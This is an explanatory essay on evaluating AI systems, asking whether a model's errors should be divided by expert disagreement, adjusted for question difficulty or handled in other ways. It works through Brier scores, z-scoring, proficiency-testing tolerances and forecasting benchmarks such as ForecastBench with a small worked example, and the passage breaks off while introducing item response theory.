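# Should AI evaluation errors be scaled by how much human experts disagreed?

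## What the question is and what expert disagreement can mean

To evaluate an AI system, researchers ask it questions, compare its answers with a reference, and report how far off the answers were. Experts disagree on many questions, such as whether a scan shows pneumonia, how likely an election result is, or which of two replies is more helpful. These experts may supply the reference or serve as a comparison for the system, so researchers have to decide whether their disagreement should change the score.

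Suppose a model misses the right answer by ten points. If twenty specialists all came within two points of it, the error looks serious. If the specialists' answers ran from 10 to 80, the same error is ordinary, and many of them did worse. Counting the second error for less would reflect that difference, which is lost if both are reported as ten, but it may also excuse bad answers on the questions where people most need good ones.

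### Measuring the miss and the disagreement

The raw error is the distance between a model's answer and the reference, before any adjustment. If the reference is 51, an answer of 55 has a raw error of 4.

Expert disagreement is how much qualified people's answers to the same item differ. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If four experts answer 48, 48, 52 and 52, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 2, while answers of 20, 20, 60 and 60 have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20.

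When experts choose among labels, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of experts who chose the most common label. If three of five doctors see a disease and two do not, the rate is 0.6. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that the rate is unknown, not 1.0, when only one doctor has labelled a case. They add that an adjudicator who settles a split between two doctors contributes one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

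Entropy also reflects how the minority answers are distributed. It is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of experts who chose answer k. It equals 0 when all the experts agree, 1 when they split evenly between two answers, and 0.97 when they split three to two. If the two dissenters also disagree with each other, the agreement rate stays at 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.37, so the choice of measure can affect which items count as contested.

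All of these measures are unreliable when few experts answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a large medical benchmark in which physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a criterion. In that benchmark, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, so almost every case is unanimous or tied.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events need a different kind of score, because the forecast is a probability and the outcome is 1 or 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of an unskilled predictor.

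The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². With a true chance of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a bolder forecast of 0.9. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for forecasting agents, states the general result that the expected score reaches its minimum, q(1 − q), when p = q.

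That minimum is above zero and varies from question to question. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.21 on an event with a 70% chance, but only about 0.05 on one with a 95% chance. A raw Brier score therefore mixes the forecaster's skill with the unpredictability of the events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also notes that a constant forecast at the base rate scores well on average when most events in a test don't happen.

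*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters when interpreting a score. On 965 test questions, its open model had an average Brier score of 0.186 before training and 0.165 after being trained on that score. Since 28.5% of the events happened, answering 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The untrained model was only slightly better than that, which 0.186 alone does not show.

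### Whether the truth ever arrives

In forecasting, the outcome becomes known only after the forecast is made. One question Turtel and colleagues used was whether US consumer prices would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in the March 2026 report. The model sees only information from before a cut-off date, and a separate resolver, which never sees the forecast, records the outcome from later news. The reference answer does not depend on expert opinion, so expert disagreement only describes how the question looked to people at the time.

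In this setting a model can also turn out to be better than the experts, which is now a practical possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported in July 2026 that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. Making allowances for what experts find hard is easy to justify when a system is far below their level, but needs more argument when it matches them.

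In the other setting, the experts' answers are the only reference. Preference data is the clearest case. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several annotators compared or rated pairs of language model replies. No later event will show which reply was better. Much medical labelling works the same way. In the test set of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Elangovan and colleagues analyse, five radiologists judged each of 500 images for nine findings, and the majority label counts as correct.

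In this second setting, a raw error is a distance from expert opinion, so it depends on whose opinion the evaluators collected. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a breast pathology study in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. It also notes that reporting guidance now recommends "reference standard" over "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain.

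Medicine still differs from taste in that a patient either has pneumonia or does not, whatever five radiologists conclude. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, similarly contrast medical conditions with linguistic categories, because a medical condition presumably has a true label even in the hardest cases. The benchmark does not contain the true label. Statistical methods can estimate how reliable each pathologist is and infer a most probable label, but the inferred label still comes from the pathologists' opinions. For a preference between two poems, there is probably no true label beyond people's opinions. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn more generally that the truth behind a label may be unknown or contested, and that it may be wrong to assume a single truth exists.

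### Why experts disagree

The size of a disagreement is weak evidence of its cause. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied how people label tweets as offensive or harmless, and sorted the causes of disagreement into four groups: slips, ambiguity, subjectivity and missing information. The same four causes also occur in tasks very different from labeling tweets.

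Slips are answers that the expert would take back on a second look. In the tweet data, for example, someone marked "In a singular voice, art across the world" as offensive. Trained professionals are inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Presumably some of the changed diagnoses came from inattention and some from the difficulty of borderline slides.

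Ambiguous items allow more than one sound reading. An annotator who has to tag "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" can defend either a place or an organisation, as *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out, unless the instructions specify which to use. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had unusually good data for telling such readings apart from mistakes. Four annotators had judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, and two months later had reviewed the pooled judgements, including their own. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs than on other pairs, partly because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. But the annotators were no more likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs, and if anything were somewhat less likely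 to. Most of the labels that looked like errors against the consensus were readings that the annotators stood by.

People who understand an item the same way can still disagree about it because their values and tastes differ. One model used 356 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, another used 53, and the annotators split over which answer was better. Zhang and colleagues found that length preferences played a part in 38% of the disagreements they sampled from one dataset and 44% of those from the other. Over 75% of disagreements involved style, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and they conclude that annotator error was not the main cause.

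The remaining cause of disagreement is lack of information. The first tweet in a thread is hard to judge without the rest, and whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. In forecasting, nobody knows the decisive fact, and people make different assumptions about it.

In the benchmark that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Other physicians had tagged a subset of these cases by type of uncertainty. In that subset, the disagreement rate was 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was unclear, 13.4% where the only uncertainty lay in the medicine itself, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The last two rates are surprisingly close, perhaps because physicians find it easy to agree that a question is open. Their similarity counts against treating disagreement as a simple measure of how hard a question is. However, the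 tags explain only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement in the benchmark has no known cause.

The mix of causes varies by task, and even specialists find the causes hard to separate. Sandri and colleagues examined 2,574 tweets on which five annotators were not unanimous. They attributed the disagreement mainly to subjectivity in 1,699 tweets, ambiguity in 503, missing information in 360 and slips in 12. The dataset had already been screened for careless workers, which helps explain why there were so few slips. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and when a second linguist classified a sample, the two linguists agreed only moderately.

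These causes call for different treatment of a model's error. If experts disagree because of slips, averaging more answers will remove much of the spread, and there is little reason to excuse the model. If they disagree because of taste, a model that sides with the minority may not have erred at all. If they read the question in two different ways, the mean can be an answer no expert gave, as 40 is when half answer 20 and half answer 60. The case for leniency is strongest when the experts lacked information and the model lacked it too. The standard deviation alone can't distinguish these causes, since any of them can produce a value of 20.

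Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or items that nobody could have labelled. High agreement can also mislead, since experts may all make the same mistake, which would not show in the spread of their answers.

### Five positions and one example

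Researchers who want to take expert disagreement into account, or to keep it out of the score, can do one of five things:

- They can divide each raw error by the expert disagreement on that item, which expresses the miss in units of the experts' own spread.
- They can subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score, as in the difficulty-adjusted Brier score of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*
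- They can give up the single correct answer and make the full distribution of expert answers, known as a soft label, the target for the model.
- They can use a human annotator as the yardstick and ask whether the model does as well as a person would against the other experts, an approach close to that of *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), which compares AI diagnoses with the range of expert opinions.
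- They can leave the errors unscaled and report them separately for items with high, middling and low agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

A small invented example lets us compare these methods on the same numbers. Two models, A and B, each estimate three quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. Experts have also estimated these quantities, and the true values are now known.

| | Expert mean | Expert standard deviation | Truth | Model A | Model B | Raw error of A | Raw error of B |
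|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 50 | 2 | 51 | 55 | 52 | 4 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Item 3 | 30 | 2 | 50 | 44 | 47 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean | | | | | | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Model A is clearly better than model B by mean raw error, but its whole lead comes from item 2, where the experts disagreed widely and B missed by 30. B was closer on both of the other items, with an average miss of 2 against 5 for A. The ranking therefore depends on how much B's miss on item 2 should count, given the experts' disagreement.

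Item 3 poses a different problem because the experts almost completely agreed, but their mean was 20 points off. Both models were closer to the truth than the experts were, and B was closer than A. If the true value had never become known, the expert mean of 30 would have been the reference. The errors on this item would then have been 14 for A and 17 for B, so B would have ranked second despite being more accurate.

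## The case for dividing errors by expert disagreement

Model A's lead in the example depends on item 2, where B missed by 30 points and the experts' standard deviation was 20. If competent people's answers vary that much, a competent model's answers probably will too, so one answer to such a question is a poor basis for choosing between models. Dividing the raw error on an item by the experts' standard deviation on that item gives a scaled error, here 30/20 = 1.5.

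### Why noisy items should count for less

Some kind of scaling is unavoidable when items have different units. If one question asks for an oil price and another for an unemployment rate, restating the price in cents changes the average of the two raw errors. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in one set of forecasts by replacing each error with its rank among all the forecasts on that question. Dividing by the experts' standard deviation also removes the units, and it keeps more information about the size of each error than ranking does.

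When all the items share a scale, the argument for division comes from statistics. Suppose two instruments measure the same length and are both right on average, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 20. If their readings get weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is 4w² + 400(1 − w)². This is smallest when 8w = 800(1 − w), so w is about 0.99. Each instrument's weight is proportional to one over its variance, which is why statisticians call the method inverse-variance weighting. The weighted average has a standard deviation of 1.99. A plain average has a standard deviation of 10.05, about five times that of the more precise instrument alone.

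To apply this to AI evaluation, we need to assume that a system's error on item i is typically k times σᵢ, the expert disagreement on that item, with the same k for every item. A lower k means a better system. Dividing each error by σᵢ gives a number whose typical size is k for every item, so every item is equally informative about the system.

Raw errors use the items much less efficiently. If the expert standard deviation is 2 on 90 items of a 100-item benchmark and 20 on the other 10, then under the same assumption those 10 items supply 92% of the expected sum of squared raw errors. If the errors are also normally distributed, the raw sum from all 100 items measures k about as precisely as scaled errors from 12 items would.

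The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether expert disagreement measures the noise any competent answerer would face, rather than differences of taste or interpretation.

### How division reverses the ranking of A and B

Here are the example's errors before and after scaling:

| | Expert standard deviation | Raw error of A | Raw error of B | Scaled error of A | Scaled error of B |
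|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Item 2 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean | | 5.0 | 11.3 | 1.75 | 1.17 |

B now leads, although the answers are the same, because division makes a point of error on item 2 count a tenth as much as a point on item 1 or item 3. If we normalize those weights to sum to one and apply them to the raw errors, A's average stays at 5.0 while B's falls from 11.3 to 3.3. Squaring the scaled errors, as inverse-variance weighting would, reduces item 2's weight further, to a hundredth of that of each other item.

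There is a good case for this new ranking, because B was closer on both items where the experts agreed, and a miss on such an item is harder to put down to bad luck. In general, dividing by expert disagreement reveals a model's small, repeated errors on questions specialists consider settled, which a raw average can easily hide.

However, scaling shrinks the error on item 2 so much that B would have beaten A whatever it answered there. The true value was 60, so B's worst possible answer on the 0 to 100 scale was 0. That answer would have given B a scaled error of 3.0 and a mean of 1.67, still lower than A's 1.75. People can therefore learn very little from a mean scaled error about how a model does on the questions that divide experts.

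### Three procedures called z-scoring

Researchers use the word "z-scoring" for at least three calculations, and only one of them is the division described so far:

- The evaluator divides a model's error by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. This is the scaled error.
- The evaluator scores everyone who answered a question, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Forecasting researchers do this with Brier scores, and the result is a standardised score.
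- The evaluator takes all the ratings that one person gave, subtracts that person's average and divides by that person's standard deviation. Organisers of machine-translation evaluations have used this to put strict and lenient raters on one scale.

Standardising each rater's scores corrects for that rater's scoring habits, but not for disagreement about particular items. If a strict rater gives three translations 40, 50 and 60, and a lenient one gives three others 80, 85 and 90, the 60 and the 90 both become 1.22. A translation the raters disagree about still counts as much as any other, so the success of this procedure is not an argument for dividing errors by expert disagreement.

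Scaled errors and standardised scores are more closely related, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. On item 3, the expert mean was 30 and the true value was 50. Suppose there were two experts, who answered 28 and 32. Their errors were 22 and 18, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. Model A missed by 6, so its scaled error is 6/2 = 3.0, which looks poor. Its standardised error is (6 − 20)/2 = −7, which looks excellent because lower is better. The difference comes entirely from subtracting the experts' average error, which is one way to adjust for difficulty.

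Most of the evidence for z-scoring comes from forecasting tournaments and concerns standardised scores. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the Good Judgment tournaments, which US intelligence funded. Participants picked their own questions, so someone who picked easy ones could get a good Brier score without much skill. The researchers therefore standardised the Brier scores within each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) did the same with data from a public forecasting site, for the same reason.

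The standardised scores were quite stable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people perform across questions, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. Mellers and colleagues also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed an average of 0.54 standard deviations apart over the rest of the two years. This is good evidence that the scores capture a lasting difference between people, but weaker evidence for division. Subtracting the average score already removes much of the benefit of choosing easy questions, and the results do not separate the effects of subtracting and dividing.

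*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) places z-scores at the simple end of a range of adjustments for question difficulty, and statistical models of each question and forecaster at the complex end. Karvetski and colleagues use z-scores in their study of whether written explanations predict accuracy, which covers 55,463 forecasts and their explanations from the Good Judgment data. To measure a person's accuracy over a season, they standardise the Brier score on each question, reverse the sign so that higher is better, and average the results. They correlate these averages with the explanations only for people who forecast at least ten questions with a usable explanation. To measure the accuracy of a single forecast, they subtract its Brier score from that of the recent crowd median, without dividing.

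Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, standardises Brier scores from the same tournaments and uses each forecaster's average to weight that person's later forecasts. So researchers in 2026 still divide, but by the spread of participants' scores. This only indirectly supports the calculation that put B ahead of A, which divides by the spread of expert answers.

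### When the experts almost agree

When experts nearly agree, dividing by their disagreement can turn a small error into a very large one. If the example had a fourth item on which the experts' standard deviation was 0.1, A was exactly right and B missed by one point, B's scaled error on that item would be 10. B's mean would rise from 1.17 to 3.38 and A's would fall to 1.31, so one point on a 100-point scale would reverse the ranking again. If the experts had agreed perfectly, their standard deviation would be zero and the scaled error would be undefined.

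The obvious remedies are a floor under the standard deviation and a cap on the scaled error, but they can produce different winners. With a floor of 2, B's scaled error on the fourth item is 0.5 and its mean is 1.00, so B beats A. With a cap of 3, B's scaled error on that item is 3 and its mean is 1.63, so A wins. Neither number is unreasonable, so an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can decide whether A or B wins.

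Martin encountered this problem in real data. Soon after a question opened, forecasts sometimes clustered around one value, and the few people who disagreed got enormous standardised scores. Martin judged that these scores reflected real differences but that their exact size meant little, and capped each forecaster's average at three standard deviations from the mean. Where the standard deviation was zero, Martin set the standardised score to zero. This avoids dividing by zero, but because each forecaster is compared with the other participants, a lone dissenter from a unanimous crowd would also get zero, regardless of how accurate the dissenting forecast was.

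Karvetski and colleagues used ranks for forecasts of quantities. Ranks can't grow without limit, because they have a best and a worst possible value. But they discard the size of the error, so a forecast that comes last by a small margin is penalized as much as one that comes last by a large margin.

The problem is worse for labels, because experts often agree unanimously. In the medical benchmark described earlier, the physicians agreed on more than three quarters of the cases. Entropy is zero in those cases, so an evaluator dividing by it would need a floor for most of the benchmark. Because almost every case had only two graders, the method would then mostly just give disputed cases less weight, by a factor the evaluator chose arbitrarily.

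Chemists have a more principled solution. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and gives each result x a score of z = (x − xₐ)/σₚ, where xₐ is the organiser's best estimate of the true value. This has the same form as a scaled error, but Thompson and co-authors (2006), in a protocol for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, advise against taking σₚ from the spread of the laboratories' results. They recommend that the organiser use a tolerance based on what the measurement is for and announce it before sending out the material. For example, a standard uncertainty of 10% is probably good enough for many environmental measurements, but someone pricing a shipment of scrap that contains gold needs a much smaller one.

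They object to using the participants' own spread because about 95% of laboratories then get an acceptable score in every round, however good or bad they are as a group. The score identifies outliers but doesn't show whether any laboratory is good enough. The spread also changes from round to round, so a laboratory can't tell whether it has improved. Both objections apply to AI evaluation. If a benchmark's builders replace careful experts with careless ones, the experts' standard deviation will probably grow, and every model's scaled errors will shrink even though no model has improved.

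In its standard on proficiency testing, ISO (2022), the international standards body, permits scoring criteria based on the participants' results as well as criteria independent of them, but finds that independent criteria generally have advantages. A note extends the standard's methods to expert opinion, if someone can compare the opinions objectively with a reference value or a consensus. By convention, a z-score beyond 2 calls for a look at possible causes, and one of 3 or more for corrective action.

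These thresholds give a strange result when applied to the scaled errors of A and B. A's six-point miss on item 3 scores 3.0 and would require corrective action, although A came 14 points closer to the truth than the expert mean did. B's 30-point miss on item 2 scores 1.5 and passes. Dividing every error instead by a tolerance of 5 points, fixed in advance, gives A scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and B scores of 0.2, 6.0 and 0.6. A then has the lower average, 1.0 against 2.3, and B's score of 6.0 makes its failure on item 2 obvious.

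The tolerance can vary between items. For lead in wine, the IUPAC protocol suggests a tolerance of a fifth of the concentration plus a fixed share of the legal maximum. The fixed share sets a minimum tolerance, since great precision is unnecessary for traces far below the limit. An AI evaluator could likewise allow 15 points on item 2 if a rough figure would do. The allowance should come from the needs of the people using the answers.

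Setting a fixed tolerance requires knowing what users need. Thompson and co-authors advise organisers who can't find a generally suitable tolerance to give no scores, or to mark them clearly as informal. Evaluators of a general-purpose chatbot will often be in that position, because its users have very different needs. A fixed tolerance suits a narrower system better, such as one that estimates a particular quantity for a particular clinic.

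### How standardised scores can break honest reporting

Dividing Brier scores by the standard deviation of the realised scores can also remove the incentive for honest reporting, because that standard deviation depends on how the question turns out.

Suppose two rivals forecast 0.1 and 0.3. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.16. If it does not happen, their scores are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of only 0.04. A third forecaster believes the chance is 40% and has to choose a report p. The evaluator standardises this person's score against those of the two rivals, which stay fixed whatever p is. The expected standardised score is

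0.4 × [(1 − p)² − 0.65] / 0.16 + 0.6 × [p² − 0.05] / 0.04

Lower is better, and the minimum is where 5(1 − p) = 30p. This gives p = 1/7, so someone who believes 40% does best by reporting about 14%. Here is what each forecast can expect if 40% is in fact the right probability:

| Forecast | Standardised score if it happens | Standardised score if it does not | Expected standardised score | Expected Brier score |
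|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (honest) | −1.81 | 2.75 | 0.93 | 0.240 |
| 0.30 (rival) | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.14 (shaded) | 0.56 | −0.76 | −0.23 | 0.308 |
| 0.10 (rival) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.330 |

The honest forecast has the best expected Brier score of the four and the worst expected standardised score.

Subtracting the rivals' mean does no harm, since the mean does not depend on p. The two different divisors do the damage, because they make a point of Brier score worth four times as much if the event doesn't happen. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the general result, which they credit to earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan. When a proper score is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, forecasters do best to multiply their probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight, rescale the results to sum to one, and report those instead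 of their true belief. With weights of 1/0.16 and 1/0.04, this rule turns a belief of 40% into the same 14%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes an extreme version of the same mistake. If people judge forecasters only on the occasions when a disaster occurred, forecasters have a reason to predict disasters too often.

With two rivals, a forecaster's best report, expressed as odds, is their own odds multiplied by the odds of the rivals' average. In the example, the forecaster's odds are 2 to 3 (40%) and the rivals' average is 1 to 4 (20%), so the best report is 1 to 6, or about 14%. Even a forecaster who agrees with the rivals' average of 20% should exaggerate and report about 6%. The distance between the rivals' forecasts cancels out, so the incentive to exaggerate is just as strong when they nearly agree. It disappears only when their average is 50%. In a larger crowd, the rule holds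 approximately if the forecasts are close together.

This incentive to exaggerate probably did not distort the forecasts in the Good Judgment tournaments. Mellers and colleagues told participants to minimise their ordinary Brier scores, the leaderboards showed those scores, and payments did not depend on accuracy. They standardised the scores only afterwards, for the analysis. Standardising could still have affected who looked skilled, because it favours people who exaggerate out of habit as well as those who do it on purpose. The high consistency of the scores doesn't rule this out, since habitual exaggeration may be consistent too.

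Choosing the divisor before the outcome is known fixes this problem. If the divisor is the same whether or not the event happens, it multiplies the expected Brier score by a constant, so the best report is again the true belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states more generally that a proper scoring rule stays proper under such rescaling. The standard deviation of the rivals' forecasts, rather than of their scores, meets this condition because it is 0.1 whether or not the event happens. Dividing by the spread of expert answers is therefore safer in this respect than standardising the scores.

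Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, has proposed a measure of disagreement that would also work as a fixed divisor, though the company does not present it as one. The measure is the variance of the forecasters' scores under each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes according to their probability. For the two rivals' Brier scores, with their average forecast of 20% as the chance of the event, this expected variance is 0.0064. Its square root gives a single standard deviation of 0.08, in place of 0.16 or 0.04 depending on the result.

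The forecaster must not control the divisor either. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a squared error divided by the variance that the forecaster states. Stating a larger variance always lowers the expected score, so there is no best report unless the variance has an upper limit. An evaluator who divided a model's error by the model's stated uncertainty would have this problem, and one who included the model's answer when measuring expert disagreement would have a milder form of it.

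A fixed divisor still affects where forecasters put their effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out that doubling a proper score doubles the reward for gathering information. Dividing by expert disagreement therefore makes the reward for research ten times as large on a question where the experts' standard deviation is 0.02 as on one where it is 0.2. Forecasters with limited time would gain most by refining their answers to questions that experts already agree on, which is probably not what the organisers want.

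A fixed divisor also doesn't ensure that forecasters report their true beliefs in contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives the example of a forecaster who ties with everyone else on every event but one, and who believes this last event has an 80% chance of happening. Reporting 100% gives the forecaster, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of winning the contest. The expected score is worse than if they reported 80%, but the exaggeration can still be worthwhile when only first place earns a reward.

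## The case for subtracting difficulty

Dividing by expert disagreement gave its strangest result on item 3 of the example, where model A's scaled error looked poor although A came much closer to the truth than the expert mean did. A difficulty adjustment avoids this by subtracting from each score an estimate of how large an error the question tends to produce. The estimate can be large even when experts agree, because it is based on errors rather than on the distance between the experts' answers.

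Here is the example again, with the error of the expert mean as the measure of difficulty:

| | Error of the expert mean | Raw error of A | Raw error of B | Adjusted error of A | Adjusted error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 20 | 5 | 30 | −15 | 10 |
| Item 3 | 20 | 6 | 3 | −14 | −17 |
| Mean | 13.7 | 5.0 | 11.3 | −8.7 | −2.3 |

A negative number means the model came closer to the truth than the expert mean. A's miss on item 3 now counts as a good answer, and B's miss on item 2 still counts as a bad one. A leads by 6.3 points, as it did on raw errors.

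This version of the method needs a reference that doesn't come from the experts. If the true values had never become known and the expert mean had been used as the reference, the expert mean's error would have been zero on every item, leaving nothing to subtract. That is why most work on difficulty adjustment comes from forecasting, where outcomes eventually become known.

### Shared questions and the unchanged ranking

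A's lead stayed the same for a simple reason. Suppose every forecaster answers the same n questions, forecaster f scores s(f, i) on question i, and the evaluator subtracts a number c(i) that depends only on the question. The adjusted average is

(1/n) Σ [s(f, i) − c(i)] = (1/n) Σ s(f, i) − (1/n) Σ c(i)

The last term is the same for everyone, so subtracting it shifts all the averages equally. No choice of c(i) can change the ranking or the gap between two forecasters, even if the evaluator estimates difficulty badly. Division can change both, because it changes how much each question counts.

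*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems, works through this argument for the case where c(i) is the score of a prediction market's price. When models answer the same questions, ranking them by their edge over the market gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Some benchmark designers like the edge ranking because it seems to reward independent insight, but a model that copies the price will still rank above one that forecasts independently and does slightly worse.

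Subtracting difficulty makes comparisons more precise. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a forecasting agent he had designed and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. When two forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting one's score from the other's on each question cancels out the shared difficulty. If the remaining 38% is independent noise, a comparison on shared questions needs only about 38% as many questions per forecaster as one on two separate random sets to reach the same precision.

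### When forecasters answer different questions

The ranking can change when A and B answer different questions. Suppose A had answered only items 2 and 3, and B only items 1 and 3. A's mean raw error would be 5.5 and B's 2.0, which puts B ahead, but B would have skipped the item it did terribly on and A would have skipped an easy one. Subtracting the expert mean's error gives A −14.5 and B −8.5, which puts A back in front.

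There is some reason to doubt that new lead, though. The expert mean missed item 1 by one point, so the lowest possible adjusted error on that item was −1. On item 2 it was −20. A answered two items on which it could beat the experts by a wide margin, and B answered only one.

An evaluator with no experts or market to compare against can estimate difficulty from the scores themselves. The usual tool is a two-way model:

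score of forecaster f on question i = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The evaluator fits all the effects at once. If lower scores are better, a question on which everyone scores badly gets a high question effect, and a forecaster who does better than others on the same questions gets a low forecaster effect. Statisticians call these fixed effects because the model estimates a separate number for every forecaster and every question.

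With only A and B in the data, the two-way model ranks B ahead, unlike the expert yardstick. The comparison depends entirely on item 3, the only one they share, where B was closer by three points. Items 1 and 2 affect only the estimates of their own question effects. A real benchmark has many more forecasters, who link the questions by answering several of them, but the same weakness remains wherever few forecasters answered the same questions.

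The links can also run through other forecasters. Suppose a group of people beat an old model by 0.05 Brier points on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.06 on questions from 2026. The two-way model estimates that the new model is 0.01 better than the people, although the two never answered a common question. But if the old model had become 0.02 worse by 2026 because its training data was out of date, the new model would be only 0.04 better than the old one was in 2024, and the people would still be 0.01 ahead.

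### ForecastBench and its alternatives

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasting, uses both ways of measuring difficulty. Each round has 250 market questions from forecasting platforms and 250 dataset questions that a program generates from published data. A typical market question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A typical dataset question is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

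On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's own price. This has a neat mathematical justification. As before, a forecast p of an event with true chance q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Subtracting the same expression for the market price m leaves

(p − q)² − (m − q)²

Subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's removes q(1 − q), the error nobody could have avoided when the true chance is q. The result compares how far the forecaster was from the true chance with how far the market was. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because the forecaster has no control over the market's score.

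Subtraction also removes much of the luck from a forecaster's score. Suppose the market correctly gives an event a 90% chance, and a forecaster gives it 85%. The forecaster's raw Brier score is 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it doesn't. Subtracting the market's score changes these to 0.0125 and −0.0875, so the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 0.70 to 0.10.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a two-way model to them. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model on the leaderboard, the institute noted that it had answered none of the questions put to the superforecasters, so their relative standing depended entirely on chains of comparison through other models. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the institute limits the problem of ageing models by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training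 cut-off. Dominus is the pseudonym of an analyst who recomputed ForecastBench's market scores from its public code and data.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, mainly uses peer scores in its AI tournaments. On a yes-or-no question, a peer score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the average of the same quantity for the other forecasters. Someone who gave the actual outcome 80% when everyone else gave it 60% earns 28.8 points. The same forecast earns a lower score against stronger forecasters. This doesn't matter if everyone answers every question, but a forecaster who mostly answers questions that attract experts will look worse than an equally good one who avoids them. A two-way model corrects for this by also estimating how good the other forecasters are.

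Metaculus ranks its bots by the sum of their peer scores, so skipping a question has the same effect as matching the field on it. In the spring of 2026, one bot that answered 51 of the 297 questions had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st. The rule discourages people from answering only a few favourable questions, but it also makes the official ranking partly a measure of participation.

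Prophet Arena, another benchmark for AI forecasters, also measures models against the market. By Vaticinus Research's account, it combines this with item response theory, a family of methods that psychologists developed for school tests. In a common version, the chance that a person of ability θ gets a question right is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

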